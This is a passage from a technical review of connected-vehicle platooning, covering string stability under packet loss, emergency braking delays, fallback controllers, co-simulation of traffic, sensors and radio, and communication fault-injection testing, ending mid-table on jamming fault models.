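With a lag of 0.5 s, ACC (K_a = 0) needs a time gap of at least 1 s, or 25 m at 25 m/s, while CACC with K_a = 0.8 needs at least 0.56 s, or 14 m.

The 2020 study extends this kind of bound to packet loss. Averaged over many runs, a platoon with random losses behaves like one with a perfect link and a weaker radio term, in which K_a is replaced by γK_a, where γ is the probability that a message arrives. In the example, the shortest time gap rises from 0.56 s to 0.58 s when 10% of messages are lost and to 0.71 s when half are lost. These small increases describe an average, so they don't show whether vehicles would collide in any single run.

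Published thresholds for string stability differ, partly because vehicles have different lags. *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles* (2018) reports that three trucks without V2V were string unstable at a time gap of about 0.35 s. In *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021), ACC was string stable only at time gaps above 0.5 s, while CACC was string stable at every time gap considered. The same study cites limits of around 1.5 s on both the interval between messages and their delay for maintaining string stability. At ten messages a second, a 1.5 s interval allows 14 consecutive messages to be lost.

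Proofs of string stability often assume identical vehicles, which real platoons rarely have. Abou Harfouch, Yuan and Baldi, in *An Adaptive Switched Control Approach to Heterogeneous Platooning with Inter-Vehicle Communication Losses*, call this assumption a crucial limitation.

A string-stable platoon can still crash, because string stability limits how much a disturbance grows along the line but not how large it is to begin with. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation* (Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stricter condition called external positivity, which requires that the gap never shrinks below its minimum while the vehicle ahead is moving forwards.

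### Controllers that need the leader

The law above is predecessor-following, because each vehicle listens only to the one directly ahead. A leader-predecessor-following controller also needs messages from the first vehicle in the line. Malik studied one that, with its default settings, reduces to

u_i = 0.5 a_{i−1} + 0.5 a_L − 0.3 ė_i − 0.1 (v_i − v_L) − 0.04 e_i

The index L marks the lead vehicle, e_i is how many metres too close the car is, and ė_i is the rate at which e_i grows. This controller holds a fixed distance at every speed. According to the 2018 study, string stability with a fixed distance has been guaranteed only when the leader's information reaches every vehicle.

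This allows a much shorter gap. A distance of 5 m at 25 m/s is a time gap of only 0.2 s, compared with 0.56 s in the earlier example. However, the last vehicle depends on a sender at the far end of the platoon, whose signal is weaker and may have several lorries in its way.

Malik explains that only the last term of this law relies entirely on the car's own radar. If the gap shrinks from 5 m to zero, that term commands 0.2 m/s² of braking, which is less than a driver gets by lifting off the accelerator. A vehicle with a working radar can therefore still hit the vehicle ahead, because the controller uses the radar to keep the spacing even, not to avoid collisions.

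### A worked example

Two vehicles drive at 25 m/s with a gap of 5 m. The first brakes at a constant rate until it stops, and the second brakes equally hard but starts t seconds later. Both have the same braking distance, but the second travels 25t metres before it starts to brake, so the gap shrinks by 25t metres whatever the braking rate. A delay of 0.2 s, equal to two lost messages at ten a second, closes the gap completely.

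This assumes that both vehicles reach full braking at once, that both have equal grip on the road and that the follower reacts only to radio messages. *Vehicle-to-vehicle communications for platooning* (Thunberg, Lyamin and colleagues, 2019) extends this analysis by combining packet loss and delay with speed, distance and braking capacity to find which delays still allow safe emergency braking.

Radar changes the result because the gap closes slowly. Suppose no message arrives and the radar triggers braking 0.5 s after the first vehicle starts to brake at 6 m/s². By then the first vehicle is 3 m/s slower, and the gap is 4.25 m. The second vehicle must brake at least 3² / (2 × 4.25) = 1.06 m/s² harder than the first to avoid contact, so about 7.1 m/s² is enough. If both vehicles braked equally hard, the same delay would require an initial gap of 12.5 m.

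This works only if the second vehicle can brake harder than the first. If the first is braking as hard as the road allows, the second can't brake harder, and the limit of 0.2 s applies again. One remedy is to put the vehicles that brake hardest at the back. Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann (2023), in *Cooperative Automated Emergency Braking for CAVs under Time-Varying Communication Delays*, cite an experiment with real vehicles in which the lead, middle and last vehicles braked at 4.4, 5.0 and 6.5 m/s². The leader then needs more distance to stop. From 25 m/s, it needs 71 m at 4.4 m/s², compared with 48 m at 6.5 m/s².

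With radar, the gap is smallest during braking rather than at standstill. If the follower in the example brakes at 7.5 m/s², the gap falls to 1.25 m after 2.5 s and then widens to 2.9 m at standstill. A tester who measured only the final gap would miss how close the vehicles came. Chen and Cetinkaya therefore evaluated the minimum distance over the whole manoeuvre, in simulations that combined random packet loss with sudden braking. They found that some string-stable settings kept vehicles further apart than others, and that some settings traded safety against fuel savings.

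### Braking together despite delays

The gap between two vehicles shrinks when the one behind starts to brake later than the one in front. Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann simulated a seven-vehicle platoon with 5 m gaps in which the leader repeats a brake warning until the others have heard it. The last vehicle then sends an acknowledgement, which each vehicle relays forwards. The averages below come from 100 runs for each traffic level.

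| Other traffic | Warnings per second | Repeats before the last vehicle heard | Time until the leader got its acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 8 ms |
| 50 vehicles | 10 | 0.25 | 95 ms |
| 300 vehicles, 20 messages a second each | 15 | 2.2 | 433 ms |
| 400 vehicles, 50 messages a second each | 10 | 4.3 | 1,007 ms |

In the last row, the first follower needed only one repeat on average, so it could start braking about 0.3 s before the last vehicle received the warning.

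Several strategies reduce this uncertainty but lengthen the stopping distance. In synchronised braking, all vehicles wait for an agreed time and then brake together. In another strategy, the last vehicle brakes first and each vehicle ahead of it waits for an acknowledgement from the one behind. From 100 km/h, a leader braking at 8 m/s² stops in 48 m if it brakes at once, but in 76 m if it first waits 1,007 ms. Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann propose that the vehicles brake gently at 3 m/s² while they wait, which cuts the leader's stopping distance to about 65 m. The last vehicle still brakes fully as soon as it receives the warning.

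### Why the moment of the outage matters

In Malik's controller, a vehicle that stops receiving messages keeps acting on the last values it received. Whether this is dangerous depends on what the other vehicles do next.

While the platoon is cruising, the last value received is an acceleration of zero. That value remains correct as long as the leader holds its speed, so the follower could miss 20 messages without any effect. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² during the outage and the follower doesn't react to its radar, the 5 m gap closes in 1.3 s. An outage that starts while the platoon is speeding up at 1.5 m/s² is worse, because the follower keeps accelerating while the leader brakes, and the gap closes in less than 1.2 s. If the outage starts once every vehicle is braking, the follower keeps braking, which is right until the leader releases its brakes. In Malik's simulations, collisions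 were likewise most frequent when jamming began during acceleration and less frequent when the vehicles were already slowing down.

Randomly timed outages are therefore a poor way to test a platoon. If an hour of driving contains two hard stops, a half-second outage at a random moment covers the start of one about once in 3,600 tries. Testers can instead repeat the same manoeuvre and shift the outage between runs, for instance in steps of 50 ms from one second before braking to one second after it, which takes 41 runs for each outage length. They should do the same around the change from accelerating to braking. The step should be shorter than the message interval, because a shift of a few milliseconds can decide whether the first message about the braking gets through.

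### Falling back when the link fails

Before a car can fall back, it has to detect the loss, which it can only do by noticing that an expected message hasn't come. The threshold for triggering the fallback is a compromise between reacting quickly and falling back unnecessarily. The table uses the two channels from the earlier calculation, with 10% loss and ten messages a second. The two-state channel loses messages in bursts.

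| Fallback starts after | Gap used up at 25 m/s if the leader brakes at the start of the silence | Starts per hour, independent losses | Starts per hour, two-state channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 missed message | 2.5 m | 3,240 | 720 |
| 3 in a row | 7.5 m | 32 | 461 |
| 5 in a row | 12.5 m | 0.3 | 295 |

With a 5 m gap, only the first rule is fast enough, and it starts the fallback almost once a second on the channel with independent losses.

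When messages are lost, the following car can try to estimate the acceleration of the vehicle ahead from radar readings of its speed. If each reading has an error of 0.1 m/s and readings come every 0.1 s, the difference between two consecutive readings gives an acceleration with an error of about 1.4 m/s². Fitting a line through half a second of readings cuts the error to about 0.24 m/s², but the estimate is then a quarter of a second old. At 25 m/s, this delay alone adds 6.25 m to the gap needed to avoid a collision if the follower can't brake harder than the vehicle ahead.

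Vehicles can also respond by widening the gap. The controller of Böhm and colleagues follows a weighted mix of the speeds of vehicles further ahead, which lets a car drive closer than its own reaction time would allow. Their test vehicles take 1.2 s to adapt to a speed change, and radio delay adds to this. In their four-vehicle platoon, the last vehicle and the one ahead of it each aim for a time gap of 0.8 s. These two gaps must add up to at least the last vehicle's total delay, so they can stay at 0.8 s until the radio delay exceeds 0.4 s. At a radio delay of 0.6 s, the largest the design allows, the last vehicle has to widen its time gap to 1.0 s.

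The scenario was run in simulation and on 1:10-scale vehicles with artificial delays. The first increase in delay had no visible effect, because the controller only had to change its weights. After the second increase, the last vehicle dropped back, and in the simulation it closed the gap again when the delay fell.

The simplest fallback is to switch to radar-only ACC. Malik tested this by adding a check that the latest message had arrived within 100 ms. Of 3,575 simulated runs with jamming, 1,475 (41%) ended in a collision without a fallback, and none did with the switch to ACC. An alternative, which kept a modified form of the original control law, used the radar and increased the spacing, cut collisions by up to 66% at high noise levels. These results show that the original law made poor use of its radar, but they don't show that switching to ACC would be enough under harder braking than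 the simulations included.

Hasan, Al Ahad and colleagues, in *A Fault-Tolerant Controller Manager for Platooning Simulation*, describe fallback software that steps a platoon down through different controllers as failures occur. *A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios* (2025) instead describes a lidar-based controller that runs in parallel with the normal one, and notes that research on such fallbacks is limited.

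### Hazards of the switch itself

When a car changes from CACC to ACC, its target distance changes suddenly. If it is driving 5 m behind the vehicle ahead and the ACC target is 30 m, it is 25 m too close. In the first control law, with K_p = 0.2, this error alone commands 5 m/s² of braking. The vehicle behind, which may also have lost its link, must then react to needless emergency braking. The controller should therefore increase the target gap gradually.

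Widening the gap gradually leaves the car too close for longer. Opening a gap from 5 m to 30 m at a speed difference of 2 m/s takes at least 12.5 s. If all seven vehicles of a platoon lose their links, the last one has to fall 150 m (6 × 25 m) further behind the leader, which takes 75 s at the same speed difference. To open all the gaps in 12.5 s, the last vehicle would have to drive 12 m/s slower than the leader. Böhm and colleagues proved that each of their vehicles stays stable no matter how quickly the radio delay varies within its limits. But their guarantee against collisions covers only the steady state, and they leave safety while the gap is changing to future work.

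A platoon can break up when only one of its vehicles changes mode. Ghosh and Roy (2025), in *Assessment of Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Algorithm for CAV Platoons Using SUMO*, simulated 12 vehicles on a ring road and sent the eighth a false signal that switched it from highway settings (0.5 s time gap) to urban settings (1.3 s). It fell further and further behind until CACC disengaged in that vehicle and all those behind it. An attack caused this switch, but a fallback triggered by lost messages could have the same effect if it widens one vehicle's gap too far.

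An intermittent link repeats these hazards. Each time the link returns, the car closes the gap, and each time it drops out, the car brakes to open it again. This regularly disturbs the vehicles behind, and a string-unstable platoon amplifies the disturbance. Designers can make the car quick to widen the gap and slow to close it. But a rule that lets the car close the gap only after 50 messages in a row would rarely be met, because a link that loses 10% of its messages delivers 50 in a row about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). A limit on the share of messages lost over ten seconds or more would be easier to meet. Böhm and colleagues say their controller should respond only to lasting changes in delay, not to rapid jitter, but they haven't yet developed a rule to tell the two apart.

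Testers should therefore include links that fail and recover repeatedly, because a single long outage triggers the switch only once. The intervals should be close to the time the car needs to change its gap. The test should also cut the link again when the car is halfway through closing the gap, because the car is then speeding up and the last acceleration value it received may be positive.

Most of these results come from simulation. The delays on the 1:10-scale vehicles were artificial, and small vehicles don't reproduce the air resistance or engine behaviour of real ones.

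## Simulating vehicles, sensors and radio together

A tester can study a platoon by choosing at random which messages are lost, because the vehicles stay in line and block each other's signals in much the same way throughout. At a junction, the losses depend on how the vehicles are driven. For example, a lorry passing between the roadside unit and the car approaching the parked van may block a message, so the car keeps its speed and soon leaves the lorry's radio shadow. If the message had arrived, the car would have slowed down and might have stayed in the shadow longer, missing later messages.

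The vehicles' positions determine which radio paths are clear, and so which messages arrive. Those messages change how the vehicles drive, which changes their positions. A realistic simulation has to reproduce this loop, but the common simulators each cover only part of it. Testers therefore use co-simulation, in which separate simulators of traffic, vehicles, sensors and radio run together on a shared clock.

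### Replaying a recorded network trace

A simpler method is to record which messages arrive on a real road, and when, then replay the recording in the test. *Fresh, Not Full* (2026) evaluated fusion using such recordings from real C-V2X links. At ten frames a second, the receiver fused features that were eight frames (0.8 s) old. A car at 50 km/h moves 11 m in that time. One frame of delay reduced accuracy about half as much as eight frames did. A recording preserves such delays and the bursts of lost messages that a fixed loss rate leaves out.

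But a recorded trace stays the same when the car drives differently. Suppose a lorry blocked the link between 3.0 and 3.5 seconds into the recording, when the car was about 42 m along the street. In the test, the car brakes early and has covered only 33 m after three seconds, and the link would be clear there. The replay still drops those messages, then delivers later ones when the lorry would block them. Indexing the trace by position instead of time helps only if the lorry is parked.

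A trace also fixes the load on the channel, so replacing 1.2 kB object lists with 84 kB features adds no congestion to the replayed link. Replay therefore suits open-loop comparisons of fusion methods, where the positions are fixed anyway. For closed-loop tests, *NLOS Dies Twice* (2023) linked three simulators so that the radio conditions matched the traffic scene rather than averages from unrelated road tests.

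### The simulators

| Simulator | What it computes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO | Movements of thousands of vehicles, using rules for following and changing lanes | Sensors, 3D surroundings and detailed vehicle dynamics |
| CARLA | Camera, lidar and radar data, and vehicle motion in a 3D world | Standard traffic-flow models and radio protocols |
| AWSIM | Sensor data and vehicle motion for the open-source driving software Autoware | Large-scale traffic and radio protocols |
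| OMNeT++ and ns-3 | The transmission and reception of each message | Sensors and driving |

OMNeT++ and ns-3 are general network simulators that need extensions to simulate vehicle radio. Veins links OMNeT++ to SUMO, and Artery adds the European ITS-G5 protocols. For ns-3, ms-van3t provides the ETSI messages over 802.11p, LTE-V2X or 5G-V2X. Most of these links use SUMO's Traffic Control Interface (TraCI), which lets other programs read and change the traffic during a simulation.

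Some platforms use a separate program to manage the exchange between simulators. In the co-simulation tool of the US Federal Highway Administration's CARMA programme, MOSAIC synchronises SUMO and CARLA, according to *A Cooperative Perception Environment for Traffic Operations and Control* (2022). In their survey *Integrating Cybersecurity in V2X*, Gularte, da Costa and colleagues (2024) find that researchers increasingly combine simulators to compensate for each one's limitations.

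### One step of OpenCAMS

OpenCAMS, an open-source platform that Ahmad, Abrar and colleagues (2025) present in *OpenCAMS*, links SUMO, CARLA and OMNeT++. OMNeT++ starts SUMO, which then waits for two programs to connect: OMNeT++ itself as client 1, and a Python script that controls CARLA as client 2. Each step then runs as follows:

1. SUMO moves the traffic forward by one step, which is 0.1 s in the example command, and stops.
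2. OMNeT++ reads the vehicles' positions from SUMO and moves its radio nodes to match.
3. OMNeT++ simulates the radio traffic for that step and tells SUMO that it is ready to go on.
4. The script copies positions and traffic-light states between SUMO and CARLA, and CARLA computes its sensor data.
5. The script also tells SUMO that it is ready. SUMO starts the next step only when both clients have done so.

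If CARLA needs two seconds to compute a step's lidar data, simulated time stops in the other two programs until it finishes. Other programs can read data from CARLA during the run, but only the script may advance its clock. If a second program also advanced the clock, CARLA would run ahead of SUMO.

*Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) links the same kinds of simulator, but the network simulator controls the others.

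| | OpenCAMS | Anagnostopoulos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the next step | SUMO, once both clients are ready | Artery |
| Order within a step | Traffic, radio, sensors | Traffic, matching of SUMO and CARLA, radio, output of sensor data |
| Control of vehicles | SUMO and CARLA can each control some | Either SUMO or CARLA defines the traffic for the whole run |
| Radio | C-V2X | ITS-G5 |

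The order in which the simulators run within a step affects cooperative perception. OpenCAMS finishes the radio simulation for each step before CARLA computes the sensor data, so a pedestrian detected in one step can't be included in a message until the next.

The links that Ahmad and colleagues describe carry positions and traffic-light states but not detections, so a tester who wants to send the roadside unit's object list over the simulated radio has to add that connection. *ms-van3t-CARLA*, by Risma Carletti, Casetti and colleagues, presents a platform built for this purpose. According to the ms-van3t documentation, ns-3 fetches positions and perception data from CARLA, then adds the objects received over the simulated network to the receiving vehicle's map of its surroundings.

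### Delay added by the exchange step

If simulators exchange data every 100 ms, a message that arrives 5 ms after an exchange waits 95 ms before the driving software can read it. If all senders transmit at the start of a step, messages sent over a radio with 5 ms latency and one with 95 ms latency both reach the driving software after 100 ms, so a test comparing the radios shows no difference.

The added delay can be as long as the interval between messages. For the radio-only follower in the platoon example, a delay that long has the same effect as one lost message and uses up half of the 5 m gap. With an exchange every 10 ms, the delay uses up at most 0.25 m. The simulated lidar still needs to run only at every tenth exchange, which limits the extra computation. To check whether the step between exchanges is short enough, the tester can halve it and see whether the smallest gap between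 vehicles changes.

The time step also affects the radio model, because vehicles stand still between position updates. *High-Fidelity RF Mapping* (2025), for example, sampled SUMO's positions every 0.1 s to calculate radio paths. In that time, a car at 25 m/s travels about 49 wavelengths of a 5.9 GHz signal. The simulation leaves out the fading between samples unless a statistical model adds it.

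### Computing time hidden by frozen clocks

When simulators wait for each other, computing takes no simulated time, so a simulated car gets its fusion network's result at once even if the network needs 80 ms per frame. A real car at 50 km/h would travel 1.1 m in that time before it could react.

One remedy is to measure the computing time on the car's own hardware and delay each result by that long in simulated time. The run stays repeatable, but the tester has to measure how the time varies, because a crowded scene can take longer than an empty one. The other remedy is to let the simulated clock run during the computation. *CADET* (Sharma, Wang and Srivastava, 2026) does this by departing from CARLA's synchronous mode, so the scene moves on while the car waits for a command. It runs the detection software on real computers and passes its data through an emulated network with chosen or recorded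 delays.

In one test, a car followed another that braked hard. The follower either received a braking message by radio or sent its camera images to a cloud server for detection. The larger detection models took 30 to 50 ms per image. The follower collided when it relied on these models with network delays at the 90th and 99th percentiles (up to 100 ms), but never when it received the braking message. A simulator that paused its clock during detection would have left out the 30 to 50 ms. The follower had no radar, so the test is weak evidence of how much a braking message would help a normal car.

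In a second test, similar to the van example, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a truck into the path of a car travelling at 32 km/h. In poor visibility, the car's own camera typically detected the pedestrian too late, while a roadside camera detected them early enough to leave a positive safety margin. But when five to ten other vehicles also sent requests to the roadside unit, its detection time rose above 100 ms. A simulator that pauses simulated time while the roadside unit's software runs would not reproduce this overload.

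If the simulation clock keeps running while the software computes, the result depends on the test computer. When the simulator runs at half of real speed, for example, 100 ms of computing counts as only 50 ms of simulated time. Results may also vary between runs, although Sharma and colleagues found less than 5% variance in safety measures when they ran identical scenarios 20 times.

### Different maps, shapes and dynamics

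SUMO uses a flat network of lanes, CARLA a 3D world and OMNeT++ a set of building outlines. Conversion tools can create one of these maps from another, but they can't supply information that the original lacks. In *Virtual Roads, Smarter Safety*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2025) built a model of real roads from OpenStreetMap and drone surveys. Gaps in the map data led to missing junction points, disconnected lanes and undefined turning paths, which the team had to repair partly by hand.

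Vehicle positions can differ even when the maps match, because SUMO gives the position of a vehicle's front bumper and CARLA that of its centre. Without a correction, a car 4.5 m long appears 2.25 m too far forward in CARLA, which alone reduces the IoU to 0.33. Testers can detect this error by parking a car at a known spot and reading its position from every simulator.

OpenCAMS exports each building in CARLA's invented towns as a bounding box, which causes errors in the radio model. If an L-shaped building fills 300 m² of a 20 m by 20 m plot, its box fills all 400 m², and the simulator weakens signals that cross the empty corner. The export includes only buildings, so the parked van would hide the pedestrian from CARLA's cameras but would not weaken the signal in OMNeT++ unless the tester adds it there.

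Vehicle dynamics differ as well. Cars in SUMO can reach the commanded deceleration within one simulation step, while real brakes lag. With a lag of 0.5 s, a car told to brake at 6 m/s² travels 1.7 m further in the first second than one without lag. A platoon test in SUMO therefore needs a lag model, or the simulated gaps will be too favourable. Zhang, Yue and their co-workers model tyres and suspension with the physics engine PhysX for this reason.

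The simulators also need to include each other's vehicles. If a car exists only in the traffic simulator, a CARLA car can drive through it. *A Corridor-Scale CARLA-VISSIM Co-Simulation Framework for Multi-Intersection Urban Traffic* (2026) calls this ghosting and avoids it by exchanging all vehicles' states between the simulators at a fixed time step.

### Vehicles and bridges missing from the radio model

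Simple path-loss models depend only on distance, and some standard ones add a random chance of blockage. The 3GPP model that ms-van3t uses gives the probability of a clear line of sight at distance d, in metres, as

P = min(18/d, 1) × (1 − e^(−d/36)) + e^(−d/36)

At 50 m, this is 52%, whether the street is empty or a lorry is between the vehicles. The average across many random links may be about right, but the links the simulation treats as blocked are not the ones the lorry would block. For the pedestrian behind the van, a tester needs to know whether the camera view and the radio path are blocked at the same time.

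Ray tracing avoids this by following signals through a 3D model as they reflect off or pass through objects, including vehicles. *VaN3Twin* (Pegurri, Gasco and colleagues, 2025) added the ray tracer Sionna RT to ms-van3t and simulated 20 vehicles in a city, half with 802.11p radios and half with 5G-V2X on the same channel. Even when given the ray tracer's line-of-sight result for every link, the standard model predicted that 93% of the 5G-V2X packets would arrive, while the ray-traced model predicted 84%. The two disagreed on 31% of the individual packets. A model can therefore predict a roughly correct delivery rate but get the timing of the losses wrong.

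A flat map causes a similar error at bridges. In *Highly Detailed Simulation for Connected Automated Vehicle Cooperative Driving*, Fizulin, Dolgov and Karpukhin (2026) simulated a car on an overpass transmitting to another on the road below. With the full 3D model, the link was out 42% of the time. When they flattened the scene to one level, the outages disappeared and the signal loss changed by about 10 dB on average. The result covers one link at one bridge, so it shows that the error can be large but not how common it is.

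### Random seeds

Simulators use random numbers for departure times, driver behaviour, radio fading and channel access. A seed is the starting value that makes a sequence of random numbers repeatable. Without the seed, a tester who finds one collision in 300 runs may not be able to produce it again. Each simulator can have its own seed, so the tester has to record all of them.

Fizulin and colleagues list what else is needed to repeat their study: the map area and its export date, the settings for assembling the 3D scene, the traffic routes, the conversion between coordinate systems and the ray tracer's settings. The export date matters because volunteers keep editing OpenStreetMap, so the same area may contain a new building a month later.

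Running two software versions with the same recorded seed doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If the new version sends one extra message, every later random draw can go to a different message, which changes the whole radio channel. Giving each vehicle and each purpose its own random sequence limits this effect. The tester should still compare the versions over many seeds, because a single seed may favour one of them by chance.

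### Fidelity and speed

The best level of detail usually varies between simulation runs. *OpenCDA* (2021) describes a cooperative driving platform that can run CARLA alone, SUMO alone or both, and advises users to choose based on what they want to evaluate.

| Question | What the simulation needs |
|---|---|
| How many lost messages can a platoon tolerate? | Vehicle dynamics and a model of losses in bursts |
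| Do messages still arrive when 300 vehicles transmit? | Traffic and a detailed network simulator |
| Does the planner brake correctly for a reported pedestrian? | Object lists with realistic errors, and a loss model |
| Can a fusion network use old or incomplete features? | Simulated lidar or recorded sensor data, and measured delays |
| Does one lorry block both the car's view and the message? | Sensors and ray-traced radio in the same 3D scene |

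Object lists take much less computing power to simulate than lidar, but the tester has to add sensor errors. A list taken directly from the simulator gives the exact position of every pedestrian, so a test with it can't show how the system handles missed or phantom objects. Simulated lidar can also be inaccurate, because a scene that looks real to a camera may not represent lidar or radar signals equally well, as Cieszynski (2024) points out in *Standardisation of Vehicle Simulation Interfaces for VTE*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory.

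The *VaN3Twin* study includes run times for ray tracing on one workstation. Each calculation covers the paths between all vehicles, and the program stores the result until a vehicle has moved far enough to require a new one.

| Vehicles | Average time per calculation | Slowest 5% took longer than | Requests answered from stored results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 169 ms | 204 ms | 92.7% |
| 20 | 233 ms | 296 ms | 98.5% |
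| 60 | 446 ms | 848 ms | 99.6% |

Detailed radio simulation of a 20-second scene with five vehicles takes about 34 seconds with a new calculation every 100 ms (200 calculations), and 5.6 minutes with one every 10 ms. With 60 vehicles, the times rise to 1.5 and 15 minutes. Lidar simulation and the driving software add to these times. Ahmad and colleagues list the hardware that OpenCAMS needs but report no run times.

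Ray tracing takes 34 seconds per case, so running every case in the three-agent grid for the van scene would take more than a year on one machine. A tester can instead run a large sample with object lists and a loss model, then repeat the collisions and near misses in the detailed simulator. The tester should also repeat some of the seemingly harmless cases, because the simple model may have missed losses that make them dangerous.

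### Comparing simulators with measurements

Pegurri, Gasco and their colleagues also compared *VaN3Twin* with drives on real roads. A stationary car sent status messages over 802.11p while another drove past and recorded which messages arrived and how strong the signal was. The researchers then simulated the same drives with and without ray tracing and counted how often the simulated and real outcomes differed.

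| Share of reception outcomes that differed from the measurement | Standard model | Ray tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Open countryside near Vercelli, Italy | 12.8% | 6.5% |
| City centre of Turin | 27.9% | 8.2% |

The gain was larger in the city, where the standard model jumped between two states, clear and blocked, while the real signal changed gradually. *Toward Digital Network Twins* (2025) also found that ray tracing consistently outperformed statistical models when there was no line of sight. But the drives involved one sender and one receiver on a quiet channel, so they don't validate the simulation of 20 vehicles with two competing radio types. The study also didn't test whether a simulated car brakes where a real one would.

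Ray tracing can also run alongside real traffic in a digital twin, a simulation of a particular place that live data keep up to date. Pegurri, Habu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Networks Before They Happen*, built one for a street on a Tokyo campus. Two stationary vehicles communicated at 60 GHz while a third drove between them and at times blocked the link. The twin predicted the third vehicle's position half a second ahead and calculated the signal strength for that moment. Its average error was at most 1.01 dB, and 95% of the errors were below about 3 dB. Part of this accuracy comes from using live signal measurements to correct the predictions.

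The whole process took 250 ms on average at the highest level of detail, which traced ten billion rays per sender. Measurement, communication and forecasting the vehicle's path took about 16 ms of this, and ray tracing took the rest. More detail therefore requires forecasting the vehicle's position further ahead, which makes the forecast less accurate.

The researchers tested the effect of such position errors in a simulation of the same street. Around the time the vehicle blocked the link, an error limit of 10 cm put the predicted signal strength off by roughly 20 dB. With a limit of 1 m, the simulation correctly predicted whether the path was clear only about 75% of the time. The effect is probably weaker at 5.9 GHz, because longer waves bend further around obstacles and blur the edge of the shadow. Still, a small error in the position of a lorry can decide whether a message about the pedestrian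 arrives. Testers should shift the lorry slightly between runs, since a single run at its nominal position may wrongly show the link as clear or blocked.

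## Injecting communication faults

Simulations of ordinary traffic rarely produce a lost or late message at a critical moment. Testers therefore use fault injection, deliberately introducing a defined fault into a running system to observe the effect. In the van scene, a tester could delete the roadside unit's messages for half a second just before the pedestrian steps out, then check whether the car still stops. According to Malik's 2026 thesis, ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, recommends fault injection to show that safety mechanisms work.

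### Where to put the fault

| Place | What the tester changes | What it represents well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio signal | Noise or signal strength at the receiver | Losses that depend on distance and message length | Wrong content in a valid message |
| Packet | Whole messages, by dropping, delaying, reordering or duplicating them | Outages and slow networks | The link between vehicles' positions and losses |
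| Message content | A position, speed or timestamp | Faulty sensors and clocks, and dishonest senders | Losses on the way |
| Fusion input | The object list or features just before merging | Detection and alignment errors | Every earlier step, including checks that would reject the data |

A receiver discards any packet that fails its error check, so radio noise produces missing messages, not slightly wrong ones. To imitate a bad link, a tester should therefore drop packets and let the car's own software handle the loss. Adding random noise to the shared features is a better imitation of compression errors. The 84 kB of features in the earlier example fill 40 packets. If the link loses 10% of packets independently, four of the 40 are missing on average, and all 40 arrive in only 1.5% of frames (0.9⁴⁰). When packets are missing, the fusion network gets a grid with holes, or nothing if the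 software needs every packet to unpack the frame.

Delaying a message and falsifying its timestamp are also different tests. If the network delays a message by 300 ms, the timestamp is still right, so the receiving car can correct for the age of the data. If the message arrives at once but carries a timestamp 300 ms too old, the same correction places a vehicle 4.5 m too far ahead if it is travelling at 15 m/s.

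Messages with false content pass the error check. A digital signature doesn't stop them either, because it proves who sent a message, not whether the position in it is right.

Changing the fusion input is the quickest method because it needs no radio model and works on recorded data. But it can create situations that the complete system would prevent. For example, if the tester inserts a two-second-old box directly into the fusion software, the age check that would have removed it never runs.

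### A campaign step by step

Malik, Maleki and colleagues (2022), in *ComFASE*, describe an open-source tool that runs such tests in large numbers. It works with OMNeT++, SUMO, Veins and Plexe, an extension of Veins that simulates platoons. A campaign has five steps:

1. The tester sets up the scene and the radio. In the demonstration, four identical cars drive in a platoon, and the leader's speed rises and falls in a wave that repeats every five seconds. Each car sends a message every 0.1 s.
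2. The tool runs the scene once without a fault and logs how every car moves. This reference is called the golden run.
3. The tester chooses the fault's value (here, the length of the delay), its start time and its duration.
4. For each combination, the tool runs the scene normally up to the start time, changes the radio model until the fault ends, and restores it for the rest of the 60 seconds.
5. The tool compares each run with the golden run and sorts it into a class.

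The number of runs grows quickly with the choices in step 3. Malik and colleagues used 25 start times that together cover one wave, 15 delays from 0.2 to 3.0 s, and 30 durations from 1 to 30 s, for a total of 25 × 15 × 30 = 11,250 runs. An eight-core desktop computer finished them in about seven hours, or 2.2 seconds a run. The ray-traced radio of the previous section needs 34 seconds for a 20-second scene, and at that rate the radio calculations alone would take about 13 days.

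| Class | Rule | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Same speeds as in the golden run | 0 | 0% |
| Negligible | Braking of at most 1.53 m/s², the golden run's maximum | 386 | 3.4% |
| Benign | Braking above 1.53 and up to 5 m/s² | 4,941 | 43.9% |
| Severe | A collision, or braking above 5 m/s² | 5,923 | 52.6% |

All the severe runs were collisions. The 52.6% share depends on the grid as well as on the controller. The number of collisions hardly changed once the fault lasted more than 4 s, and 26 of the 30 durations were 5 s or longer. A grid with more short faults would probably have given a lower share for the same software, and it would have made better use of the computing time.

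A run can also count as benign despite a near miss, for example when a car brakes at 4 m/s² and stops closing in at a gap of 10 cm. Recording the smallest gap in every run would reveal these cases with almost no extra effort.

### What a simulated delay does

Veins calculates a signal's travel time between two cars from their distance and the speed of light. For antennas 9 m apart, this is about 30 nanoseconds. ComFASE replaces the travel time with the chosen delay, in this campaign only for messages to and from the second car.

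A constant delay can cause an outage, stale data and out-of-order messages in the same test. Suppose the delay is 2 s and the fault lasts 5 s. The receiving car gets no messages for the first 2 s, then receives messages that are 2 s old for the next 3 s. When the fault ends, fresh messages arrive at once, but delayed ones keep arriving among them for another 2 s. A controller that doesn't check timestamps would switch back and forth between new and old accelerations. A collision alone doesn't show which of the three effects caused it. To find out, the tester can repeat the run with only one of them.

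For a total outage, Malik and colleagues set the delay to 60 s, the length of the simulation, so that no further message arrived. They needed only one run per start time, and all 25 runs ended in a collision. The third car hit the one ahead when the fault started between 17.6 and 19.4 s, the fourth when it started between 19.6 and 20.0 s, and the second at all other start times. Only the second car's link had failed, so a test that monitored that car alone would have missed more than half of these collisions. In the delay campaign, the other two cars caused about a third of the collisions.

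### Noise and signal strength

Malik later added three fault models that change signal strength instead of timing. The thesis names them after types of jamming, but each is just a number in Veins's radio calculation.

| Fault model | Number that changes | Cars affected | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage jamming | Noise power | All | 48% |
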